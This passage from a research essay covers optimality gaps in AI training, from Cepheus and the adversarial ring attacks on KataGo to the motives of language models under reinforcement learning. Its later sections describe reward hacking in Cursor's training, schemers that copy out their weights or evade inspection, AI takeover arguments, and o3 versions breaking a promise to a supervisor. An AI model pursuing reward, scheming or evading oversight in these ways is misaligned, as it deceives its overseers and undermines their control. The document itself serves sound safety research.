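To remove the simplification, the Alberta group had to solve the real game. It used CFR+, a faster variant of CFR, and compressed the results to fit on the disks of 200 computers. The run took 68.5 days and 900 core-years, the work one processor core would do in 900 years. The resulting strategy is exploitable for 0.986 mb/g.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially solved", and they give the phrase an exact meaning. Imagine someone who plays 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, always making the best possible reply to Cepheus. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand varies by about 5 big blinds (one standard deviation), so luck alone would shift this person's average by

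5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00064 big blinds, or 0.64 mb/g

A player whose true advantage is 1.64 standard errors, about 1.05 mb/g, would still have a 1-in-20 chance of being behind after a lifetime of perfect play. "Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved" sets its threshold at 1 mb/g, and Cepheus is just below it. No human could play enough hands to tell Cepheus from an exactly optimal player.

When the group put Cepheus online, the best fifth of usernames with at least 500 games lost an average of 87 mb/g to it, more than any of the earlier Hyperborean or Polaris programs did. Players had long disagreed about whether the dealer should open with a call. Cepheus's strategy suggests the dealer almost never should, since Cepheus calls there only 0.06 per cent of the time.

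Like the lookup table for noughts and crosses, Cepheus can play only one game. It stores the probability of each action at each decision point in that game, and it has no entries for other games, or even for the same game with freely chosen bet sizes.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak players

Poker is small enough to measure a program's exploitability exactly, but Go has far too many possible positions for anyone to compute optimal play. Researchers can instead look for an opponent that beats a Go program. Any such opponent sets a minimum for the program's exploitability, since the best response must do at least as well.

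In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board, usually 19 by 19 lines. They score by surrounding territory and capture groups of enemy stones by enclosing them completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against itself, and it searches ahead before each move. Researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines for one move. With a few thousand visits, KataGo is much stronger than any person.

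In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, starting from random play, solely to beat KataGo, which they kept fixed. The program could query KataGo's network for the moves it favoured in any position, but had no access to the network's weights. It trained first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to stronger versions as it began to win.

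The first attacker learned to make KataGo end the game too soon. A game of Go ends when both players pass. The attacker left stones in KataGo's territory, and KataGo passed without removing them. A human referee would treat those stones as dead and give KataGo the win, but under the computer rules KataGo had trained on, they kept the territory from counting for KataGo. This attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13 per cent as much computation as KataGo. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

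They then repeated the attack against the repaired program and got a different strategy. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, quietly surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games against the repaired KataGo playing without search. It won 97 per cent of games against the unrepaired version with 4,096 visits a move, and 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo had ten million visits a move, which takes over an hour a move on expensive home hardware. Training the attacker used about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo.

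KataGo beats professionals and the attacker beats KataGo, but the attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, so head-to-head wins don't give a consistent ranking. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and learned the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and won even after giving it a head start of nine stones, which would normally make the game hopeless for him.

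If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a program that loses 97 per cent of its games averages −0.94. Optimal play with alternating colours averages at least 0, so the exploitability of that version of KataGo is at least 0.94, on a scale whose maximum is 1.

KataGo's developers and several research groups have since tried to fix this weakness. From December 2022, KataGo's training started a tiny share of its practice games, 0.08 per cent at first, from positions in which the ring trick was already under way. The existing attacker then lost all 50 games against one of the new networks at only 32 visits, but it began winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against that network. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each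 other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a *transformer*, which can relate distant points directly.

| Defence | Attacker's win rate after further training | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, network of May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| The same, network of December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
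| The same, network of May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

The nine-round defender beat all the attackers it had met in earlier rounds. Tseng and colleagues then separately trained a new attacker with less than 5 per cent of the defender's training computation, and it won 81 per cent of games against the defender playing with 512 visits. The new attacker also used a version of the ring attack. KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online post about this research, that the attack on the transformer was a ring attack too.

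The defences did help. That last attacker won only 4 per cent of games once the defender had 4,096 visits, and more training didn't improve its results. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both types of network in one program. Using 24 games from the original attack, they found that its success rate fell from 70 to 24 per cent. Tseng and colleagues' results suggest caution about that figure, because a defence that works against an old attack may fail against a new one trained to beat it.

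Volunteers are still helping to train KataGo, and the project's site announced strong new networks in March and April 2026. The newest network attacked in the table is from May 2024, so the table doesn't show how hard the latest networks would be to beat.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is to blame, because a program that only plays equally strong opponents with the same way of thinking has little reason to explore the odd positions in which it is weak. Idealized versions of self-play provably reach unexploitable play, but the guarantee doesn't carry over to practice. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, trained an agent on two small games with a standard policy-gradient method and found it slightly more exploitable than an agent that moved at random. Better tuning can help a lot. When Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating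 Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed exact exploitability for five larger games over 7,000 training runs, well-tuned policy-gradient methods matched or beat the specialized algorithms designed for such games. The type of training method is therefore a poor guide to how far a policy is from its optimum.

### What exploitability leaves out

An exploitability score of 0.94 out of 1 makes KataGo look almost as bad as a program that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues explain why with a chess example. A strong player who can be beaten by one particularly clever line of play is clearly better than a player who always resigns, but the two are equally exploitable because the best possible opponent beats both every time.

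Chess and Go have no dice or hidden cards, so if a player always gives the same reply in the same position, an opponent who has found one winning line can repeat it forever. A single mistake that the opponent can steer towards is then enough to make the player maximally exploitable. In poker, the deal determines how often a mistake comes up, so a rare mistake reduces average winnings only slightly, and exploitability can distinguish a slightly flawed program from a terrible one.

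A high exploitability score in Go or chess should count as proof that a policy isn't optimal, but not as evidence about its strength. A low score is more informative about strength, since Rudolph and colleagues observe that in complex games a policy with low exploitability, even if it isn't zero, usually wins reliably in practice.

Timbers and colleagues also propose measuring how hard it is to learn to beat a program. They trained attackers against their own copy of AlphaZero, a program of the same family as KataGo. In Go, the attacker always succeeded eventually, but it needed much more training when AlphaZero searched more. In chess, it beat a version from early in AlphaZero's training but never learned to beat later ones. Timbers and colleagues attribute this failure to the attacker finding no first win to learn from, so the failure doesn't establish that the later versions were close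 to perfect. KataGo was a hard target by the same measure, since the attack used 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training, whereas beating a program that resigns needs none.

### When nobody knows the optimum

For a language model there is no Cepheus to play against. Nobody can list every possible response to every prompt, and a developer who rewards a model for passing tests usually doesn't know how many of the tests anyone could pass. The idea behind the Go attacks still works, because it needs only one better policy and not the best one. The optimal return J* is at least as high as the return of any allowed policy π′, so

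J* − J(π) ≥ J(π′) − J(π)

The right-hand side is a lower bound on the optimality gap of π. If the task is to play against KataGo, which is close to what self-play trains KataGo to do, then KataGo breaks even and the attacker averages 0.94. KataGo is therefore at least 0.94 short of the best possible return on that task.

Suppose a company trains a model to write code, with a reward of 1 if the code passes a task's tests and 0 if it doesn't. The model passes 620 of a fixed set of 1,000 tasks, so J(π) is 0.62. A rival model passes 710 of the same tasks, which means the first model's gap from the optimum is at least 0.71 − 0.62 = 0.09. Since no policy can score above 1, the gap is at most 0.38.

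The company may be able to raise the lower bound without a rival. Suppose its own model tries each task four times and passes at least once on 800 of them. A policy that gave the passing answer on each of those tasks would score 0.80, so the gap is at least 0.18. If J* is the best score among only the policies that one particular network can represent, this bound also requires showing that the network could learn to give those answers. The same is true of a bound based on the rival's score if the rival is a larger network.

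The comparison also has to use the same reward and tasks. A rival's higher score on a public exam doesn't measure the gap on the company's reward. π′ can be a policy that nobody would want, such as one that passes the tests by exploiting a flaw that never came up in training. If 300 of the tasks the model fails have such a flaw, the gap is at least 0.30, however good the model's honest programming is.

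If the 1,000 tasks are a random sample from a wider range, the difference of 0.09 between the two models has a margin of error of roughly 0.04, so a cautious lower bound on the difference across that range is about 0.05. The company's figure of 0.80 would carry over to new tasks only if someone could tell which of the four attempts was the passing one before submitting it, for instance by running the tests.

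A positive lower bound on the gap between a policy and its optimum is enough to show that the policy isn't optimal. If a later model scores higher on the same tasks and reward, the difference in scores is a lower bound on the earlier model's gap. Failing to find a better policy doesn't show that a policy is optimal, because the lower bound is then zero and the gap could still be any size. For example, KataGo came out in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals used it to study Go. But as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either of the two weaknesses they found until they trained a program to look for them.

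## Tracing where a gain in capability came from

A language model can improve in at least six ways, and developers usually combine several of them in one release. Only one of these, reinforcement learning, works by raising reward directly, so a large improvement over the previous model doesn't show that training has brought the new one closer to the highest possible reward.

| Source of the gain | What it optimizes | Effect on the reward gap |
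|---|---|---|
| More pretraining | Prediction of text | Often shrinks as a side effect |
| More reinforcement learning | Reward | Shrinks on the tasks used, until developers change the tasks |
| Better data or network design | Usually prediction of text | Either way, since a better network can also raise the best possible return |
| More computation when the model is used | Nothing, since the weights stay fixed | Can shrink without training |
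| Tools and scaffolding | Nothing, unless developers train the model with them | Can shrink without training |
| Choosing among candidate models | Whatever the developers compare | Depends on how closely their criteria follow reward |

### Better prediction, better data, better networks

A language model's training starts with *pretraining*, in which the network learns to predict the next token (a short piece of text) in a huge collection of documents. Developers measure success by the loss:

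loss = −average of log p(next token | text so far)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls this loss "log-perplexity". In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most other techniques in AI harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict the next token.

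*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists his figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast.

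A model that fully optimized this objective would predict text perfectly. The loss has no term for the reward that developers will use later, but better prediction can still raise that reward, because continuing a program well requires knowing how to program. In the earlier example of a company that rewards a coding model for passing tests, suppose the model passes 300 of 1,000 tasks straight after pretraining, and a successor with more pretraining passes 450. If the best possible return is the same for both, the gap between actual and best possible return is 0.15 smaller for the successor, although no update has yet strengthened any behaviour for earning reward. The smaller gap is therefore not evidence of a new interest in reward.

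Better data and network designs raise capability mostly through the same objective. Radar Digital, in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that set new records, with fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, credits rapid progress in algorithms. A better network can also widen the gap between the trained model and the best policy the network could represent. Suppose a company's finished model passes 620 tasks and the best policy its network could represent would pass 800. A model with a new design passes 700, but the best policy for that design would pass 950. The new model is more capable, but the gap has grown from 180 tasks to 250.

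A model can be highly capable without having low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) points out that developers could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss on that text would be high.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so comparing models with equal loss but unequal skill shows roughly how much later stages contribute. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The Japanese site oaoage reports in *Anthropic の研究* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127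 and 142.5. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI made o1 by applying reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. The testers used different settings for different models, so some of the score differences may come from thinking time.

Companies that build on somebody else's model offer a cleaner comparison. *Introducing SWE-2* (Cognition, 2026) describes a coding model made from Kimi K3, which had already had extensive reinforcement learning for programming. Further reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the benchmark FrontierCode from 44.2 to 50.0 per cent, and on Terminal-Bench 4 from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent. Kimi K3 still had room to improve, even though it was among the strongest open models. SWE-2 does too, because GPT-6 Astra scores 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4. SWE-2 is therefore at least 30 points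 short of the best possible score on that benchmark. The gap on its own training reward could be larger or smaller.

In May 2026 the coding company Cursor released Composer 2.5, a model built on the same base as its predecessor. Cursor says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that the model comes to solve most of its training problems during reinforcement learning, so the company selects and creates harder ones throughout the run. The model may be close to optimal on the old problems, but the harder ones open a new gap between its performance and the optimum. A developer who keeps replacing mastered tasks can therefore produce a steadily more capable model that never gets near the optimum for the tasks it currently faces.

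Cursor's run also supports the claim that reinforcement learning moves models toward reward, including reward the designers didn't mean to give. In some tasks, Cursor removed a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it, using tests to determine the reward. As the model became more skilled, it found increasingly sophisticated workarounds. Once it recovered a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third party's interface. These workarounds raised the model's reward, but they don't establish its motive, because a model that wanted only a working feature might have done the same.

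Some of the training in this stage does not aim at reward. A single failed tool call among hundreds hardly changes the final reward, so Cursor inserted a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and trained the model to respond without the hint as it had with it.

The routes also depend on each other. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, found that lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares ways of dividing a fixed computing budget between the two stages. With a weak starting model, it was better to spend more of the budget on pretraining. Giving reinforcement learning a larger share helped only when the starting model was strong enough. For larger models, extra reinforcement learning barely changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts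 would succeed, and sometimes slightly reduced it. This may mean that the extra training mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

### Gains without any training

A trained model's weights are fixed, but its scores still depend on how it is run. One KataGo network, with its weights unchanged, lost most of its games to a ring attacker when it searched 512 positions per move but beat the same attacker almost every time when it searched 4,096.

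Language models benefit similarly from longer reasoning. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's charts for o1, in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rises with the computation spent on training and with that spent on answering. Cognition's SWE-2 has several effort levels, which trade cost against performance. A buyer who moves to a higher level gets a more capable system with the same weights.

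A model can become more capable at a higher reasoning effort setting without further training, which is a direct counterexample to the premise that a more capable system is one that training has pushed further. Whether the optimality gap shrinks depends on what counts as the policy. If the reward applies at the low setting, the gap there stays the same. If the high setting is allowed too, the achieved return goes up, but the best possible return may also go up, so the gap may not shrink. Training may still have contributed to the gain. Cognition trained all of SWE-2's effort levels in a single run, so the model's ability to use extra time may come partly from reward. Longer reasoning could also affect a model's motives by letting it foresee how to get reward.

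Tools can have the same effect. If the company lets its coding model make four attempts and run the tests before submitting one, the model's return rises from 0.62 to 0.80 with no change to its weights. But when developers train with the tools in place, reward can shape how the model uses them. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor did this by using reinforcement learning in a simulated version of the software that surrounds its model.

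Developers also shape a released model by choosing among approaches and candidate models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that final training runs made up a small share of research and development computing at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Part of the rest goes to experiments, which let developers compare approaches and drop the worse ones. Keeping the candidate with the highest training reward moves the released model toward the reward optimum, while rejecting a high scorer because it cheats, or preferring a candidate that communicates better, moves it away.

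### The growing share of reinforcement learning

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calls 2018 to 2023 the era of pretraining, when OpenAI scaled it up by a factor of a million between GPT-1 and GPT-4. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis still described companies' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining. By January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026), writing for the same firm, attributed major capability gains to rapid growth in reinforcement learning compute.

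Public figures for the share vary widely:

- In February 2026, according to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026), Cursor scaled reinforcement learning up 20 times on an unchanged base model, and computation after pretraining exceeded the pretraining itself.
- *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts reinforcement learning at 17 per cent of computation in one full development pipeline, or about 1.4 million hours of processor time. That excludes the generation of training data in advance. The paper expects the share to grow as models write longer reasoning and use more tools.
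- Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, relays Cursor's figure that about 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's total computation went on Cursor's own additional training. That training normally includes more text prediction on code, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is probably lower.

Cursor's figures are high partly because it started from another company's finished model. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation, and a new base model could bring the share down again. The figures do not show what the share is at the leading laboratories. Epoch AI thinks the data on scaling reinforcement learning is limited and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, even a constant share would now produce more progress toward reward.

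The cause of recent progress is also in dispute. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress on a general capability index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same about a year later. Many people credit the later jump to coding agents that speed up AI research, but nostalgebraist asks why it couldn't be that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. This matters because coding agents could have improved any part of development, whereas reinforcement learning would tie the gain to reward.

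The share of training computation spent on reinforcement learning is fairly clearly growing, which is a reason to give the inference from high capability to full optimization more weight than it deserved in 2023. A model that owes much of its skill to reinforcement learning has had many more updates toward reward, and more chances to find high-scoring behaviour that nobody intended. But the share doesn't measure how close the policy is to optimal, because a company could double it and still widen the gap in the same year by making the tasks harder.

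### The persona selection model

If what a model learns in pretraining persists, its motives may come more from that stage than from reward. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, develops this idea. To predict a novel or an online argument, a network has to model the people in it, so pretraining teaches it to simulate many characters, or *personas*. Further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the finished model behaves. On this view, a capable model could be helpful or resentful because of the character it plays, and pretraining provides something like a prior over its motives.

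The best evidence concerns how training generalizes. Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests began to express a desire to harm people. When the requests were changed to ask for insecure code, the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The code was almost the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference alone. Marks and colleagues explain it by asking what sort of character would have given each answer. Somebody who sabotages code unasked is probably malicious, while somebody who writes flawed code on request is following instructions.

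Lu and colleagues found a direction in the internal activity of several models that separates assistant-like characters from others, and the same direction existed before the models' later training. Marks and colleagues report that when testers started a response with text about a secret goal, Claude Opus 4 continued it by naming making paperclips as the goal. They find it extremely implausible that any part of its later training encouraged that goal, which is familiar from stories about AI takeover.

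Some results fit less well. In one test, the user's text described a coin flip in which heads meant a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 preferred and tails meant one it disliked. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Its pretrained version typically gave about even odds, so later training had changed more than the Assistant's own lines. Marks and colleagues also warn that the features carried over from pretraining may be the easiest to interpret, which would make their evidence look stronger than it is.

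Their argument rests partly on the view that later training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. They call this view poorly understood, since some experiments support it and others show small models acquiring chess skills from scratch. They expect the view to weaken as developers scale up later training, which would give a network more chances to develop goals that belong to no character. Reinforcement learning can produce such goal-directed play by itself, as it does in programs that learn Go from scratch. Still, they haven't found the persona model any less useful over 2025, a year of rapid growth in this kind of training. That is an impression from their own work, and they find it plausible either that the persona model will hold up or that it will become much less useful.

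A milder change would be for the network to learn to switch between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that does this to keep users engaged, although no character wants engagement. The same kind of switching could in principle select whichever character scores best, and the system would then drift toward reward even if every character remained indifferent to it.

### Would a good enough imitator become an optimizer?

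Another argument reaches the optimum without any reward at all. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, attribute it to David Krueger and call it the simplicity of optimality argument. It concerns systems that learn only by imitating people:

1. "Accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would".
2. An imitator will probably meet some human actions whose simplest description is that they accomplish X optimally.
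3. In similar situations it will then pursue X optimally, and not as a human would.
4. The optimal way to accomplish X typically involves taking control of humanity, so that all resources can serve X.

Cohen and Hutter reject the middle two steps. A predictor has to account for all its data, and a theory that people plan perfectly in a few special contexts but behave like ordinary humans almost everywhere else would be oddly cumbersome. Krueger could avoid this problem if every action in the data were optimal, but Cohen and Hutter reply that people generally can't recognize optimal plans, so nobody could assemble such a dataset. Small games are an exception, since a computer can list perfect endgame moves in chess, but a system that copied those moves would learn only to play endgames.

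Cohen and Hutter also reply that the argument uses "competence" in two senses. The human actions in the data are competent in an everyday sense, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, but the conclusion requires competence in the sense of seizing the world to make sure the paper is good. No human has ever done that, so the two senses are easy to tell apart from the data, and an imitator clever enough to take over the world should be clever enough to notice. Someone might object that the two descriptions are so similar that a messy system could slip from one to the other. Cohen and Hutter respond that training favors explanations that fit the data better, and that an advanced learner would probably make a small change that improved the fit.

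This answers the argument as stated, but their wider case for safety also infers optimality from skill. They reason that an advanced imitator will imitate well, and that a takeover would be terrible imitation. The inference is stronger than usual here, because "advanced" refers to skill at the objective that training optimizes. But good imitation on average doesn't exclude rare failures, just as KataGo's strength didn't exclude the ring attack. The case also covers only imitators. Cohen and Hutter say that reinforcement learners are different because "their actions are selected to maximize reward", a phrase that can describe either the training program or the trained policy's choices. Today's leading models are imitators that have had a lot of reinforcement learning, so the argument applies less to them as that stage grows.

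### Checks for a new model announcement

1. Look for the base model. If it is the same as before, new pretraining from scratch can't explain the gain, though extra pretraining on top of it might.
2. Compare the old and new models at the same thinking effort and with the same tools. Any advantage that disappears came from the way testers ran the model.
3. Find out how much reinforcement learning the developers added and on what tasks. If they give only a total for all later training, treat it as an upper limit.
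4. Check whether the reward or the tasks changed. A higher score on harder tasks doesn't reveal whether the gap shrank.
5. Ask what made the developers release this version and not another, and whether they rejected candidates for cheating.
6. If the company discloses none of this, leave the source of the gain open. Don't assume it was reinforcement learning.

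## Testing whether a near-optimal score settles the motive

Suppose a developer discloses that a new model improved through reinforcement learning and earns nearly all the reward available on its training tasks. The optimality gap is then small, but concluding that the model wants reward requires the further premise that no policy with a different motive could have earned about the same score.

*Reward is not the optimization target* gives an example of why that premise is doubtful. An agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training that favours agents with more reward then equally favours agents that reach the goal and agents that reach red objects. Turner argues more generally that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies reward, and he expects there to be many such things.

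Trained agents do sometimes end up with the wrong motive. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese. On levels where the cheese lay in the corner, every training method produced policies that scored well. The paper then ran the policies on levels where the cheese lay elsewhere and counted visits to the corner, which training had never rewarded in themselves. The results suggested that the policies could still pursue the corner, so missing the cheese didn't mean that the mouse couldn't navigate.

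Turner's argument works cleanly only if reward always occurs together with the things that usually accompany it. Real training sets include tasks with mistakes, and on those tasks a model that cares about the task's purpose earns less reward than a model that cares about the score.

### Three policies with nearly the same score

Take again the company that rewards a coding model for passing tests, and give it 1,000 training tasks. In 980 of them the tests are sound. In the other 20 the tests contain a mistake, so correct code fails. For ten of the faulty tests, the model can open a file that lists the expected answers. For the other ten it can't, but hints elsewhere in the project give those answers away. The company trains three models, each able to write correct code for every task:

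- The craftsman favours code that does what the user asked for. It fails all 20 faulty tests and scores 980.
- The *kludge*, a mixture of narrow motivations that together score well, shares the craftsman's motive but has also picked up a habit of returning whatever answers a visible test file lists. It scores 990.
- The reward-seeker works out what the tests will accept and supplies that. It scores 1,000.

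Their optimality gaps are 0.02, 0.01 and zero. Now give them work in which the test and its purpose come apart.

| Situation | Craftsman (980) | Kludge (990) | Reward-seeker (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visible test expects the wrong drug dose | Calculates the right dose and fails | Returns the wrong dose and passes | Returns the wrong dose and passes |
| The task is too hard, but the model can edit the file that sets its reward | Fails | Fails | Edits the file |
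| A customer wants code and nobody scores it | Writes correct code | Writes correct code | Depends on whether it thinks somebody might score it |

On the drug-dose task, the kludge and the reward-seeker give the same dangerous answer, though only the reward-seeker is aiming at reward. When the task includes an editable file, the kludge behaves like the craftsman. None of the 1,000 training tasks included such a file, so nobody could have detected this difference between the kludge and the reward-seeker from their scores.

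Even on the tested tasks, models with different motives can get the same total. A less skilled reward-seeker that passed every faulty test but failed 20 difficult ones would score 980, the same as the craftsman. The company could tell them apart only by looking at which tasks each model failed.

### How a motive gains influence

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, offer a method for working out which motives training should favour. Their unit is the *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside the AI that affects its actions, such as one that makes a robot reach for rubbish when rubbish is in view. A pattern has influence to the degree that the AI would act differently without it. One illustrative way to put a number on this is to disable the pattern and compare:

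influence in a situation = KL(action probabilities without the pattern ‖ action probabilities with it)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training selects a pattern when the pattern's influence grows.

A motivation, in this model, is a pattern that makes the policy more likely to take actions the pattern predicts will lead to some result X. X can be as broad as gaining long-term power or as narrow as closing every bracket in a program. The term describes behaviour and implies nothing about the internal machinery. Mallen, who wrote the text, acknowledges that the definition can fit any behaviour, since one can always invent a motive for each action in each situation. So a motive is useful for prediction only if it covers situations that nobody has yet observed.

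The method then places each candidate motive on a causal graph. For a coding agent whose reward adds up the tests it passes and a score from a *reward model* (a second network trained to grade responses), the central chain is:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

Deployment means the period when the AI is doing useful work, inside the company or outside it. An analyst using the graph works through these steps:

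1. Choose a motive, for instance a wish for as many paperclips as possible in the long run.
2. Work out what a competent system with that motive would do in training. A paperclip-seeker would want influence later, when it could act on its wish, so it would earn high reward now.
3. Follow the arrows to see how much those actions raise the pattern's own influence in deployment. That amount is the motive's *fitness*.

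A policy can score well in training even when the thing it wants has no effect on reinforcement. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file where the developers store its rewards. If its best option is to pass the tests, it earns as much as any reward-seeker. If it learns to alter the log while the training program uses a separate copy of the reward, it earns less, because it spends effort on a number that has no effect on training. Here the policy scores worse because it became more capable, contrary to the inference that a more capable policy is closer to optimal.

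The motives that developers intend are usually less fit than some others. The craftsman, for example, loses 20 points for doing what its makers wanted. Developers can narrow the gap by fixing the tests, or by *inoculation prompting*, which means changing the training instructions to ask for whatever the tests reward.

### Three groups at the top

On this simple graph, Mallen and Shlegeris find three groups of motives that reach the maximum.

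*Fitness-seekers* want influence in deployment itself, or something that comes just before it in the causal chain. They include the reward-seeker and the *influence-seeker*, which will give up reward to keep its influence over the AI's behaviour. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay by Mallen for the AI safety organization Redwood Research, adds a variant that cares only about the reward credited to the single action it is taking. Developers typically give a language model one reward at the end of an attempt, so this variant behaves the same way as an ordinary reward-seeker and earns the same reward. The two could still pose different risks, because it is nearly impossible to take over anything in one action.

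*Schemers* want something that comes after deployment in the chain, and they seek influence as a means to it. Almost any long-term goal could lead to scheming, because long-term power helps achieve nearly all of them. Mallen therefore expects schemers to try to gain power once deployed. He also notes that they may fall a little short of the maximum, because a schemer might risk its position by copying its weights out of the company, bargaining with developers, or misjudging a *honeypot*, which is a staged opportunity to misbehave.

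*Optimal kludges* combine several motives with the right weights. Each motive needs to correlate with reward only in the situations where it is active, so a kludge can include fixed rules and rote habits as well as goals. Anthropic researchers produced a model that cared about reward hacking (getting reward in ways the designers didn't intend) when coding but behaved well in chat. A kludge's behavior in deployment depends on which motives it combines. Some kludges would seize power if given the chance, while others would behave much as they did in training.

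These groups do equally well only on a graph where reward alone determines which models gain influence. Companies also inspect their models before release and change the training when they dislike what they see. A plain reward-seeker does worse once the graph includes this, because inspection can expose it. Influence-seekers and schemers have a reason to pass inspection, so careless inspection may favour them.

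### Offering reward for bad behaviour

One form of inspection is the *honest test*, in which developers truthfully offer the AI high reward for doing something harmful or useless. In Redwood Research's version, the developers give the AI full control of its weights and training process inside an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should do so, even knowing that the developers will then try to train the tendency away. An influence-seeker should decline in order to protect its position, and a schemer should usually decline for the same reason. A kludge accepts only if one of its habits happens to apply.

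Acceptance is therefore much more informative than refusal, which is equally consistent with a craftsman, an influence-seeker and most schemers. A reward-seeker may also refuse because it doesn't believe the offer. It has good reason for doubt, since the developers could interrupt it moments later and train against what it did. A record of honesty from the developers might make the offer more believable. Training the model to refuse such offers wouldn't help, because the model may just learn to disbelieve them, or the training may replace a visible reward-seeker with a hidden influence-seeker.

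Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, took a different route that needs no offer. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, starts from the problem in the table above. While the grader (whatever process scores the output) and the developer want the same thing, a reward-seeker and a well-intentioned model behave identically. So the researchers changed what the model believed. They made two copies of it and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One set described graders that reward finishing the task at any cost and a company leadership that wants honesty. The other set reversed the two. The measure is the difference in behaviour:

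grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the model believes graders reward it − rate when it believes they reward the opposite

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then can't finish its task without that tool. The researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 that were saved during reinforcement learning and had no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed graders rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed they rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 points. An earlier version broke its promise 40 and 24 per cent of the time, a gap of 16 points.

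This is good evidence that the late version's honesty on this task depended on its beliefs about grading. The earlier version's smaller gap shows that the documents alone didn't create that dependence. The researchers used documents rather than plain statements in the prompt because models may not take a prompt at face value. When one model was shown a grader's preference in the prompt, it called it a trap and sided with the company's leadership instead.

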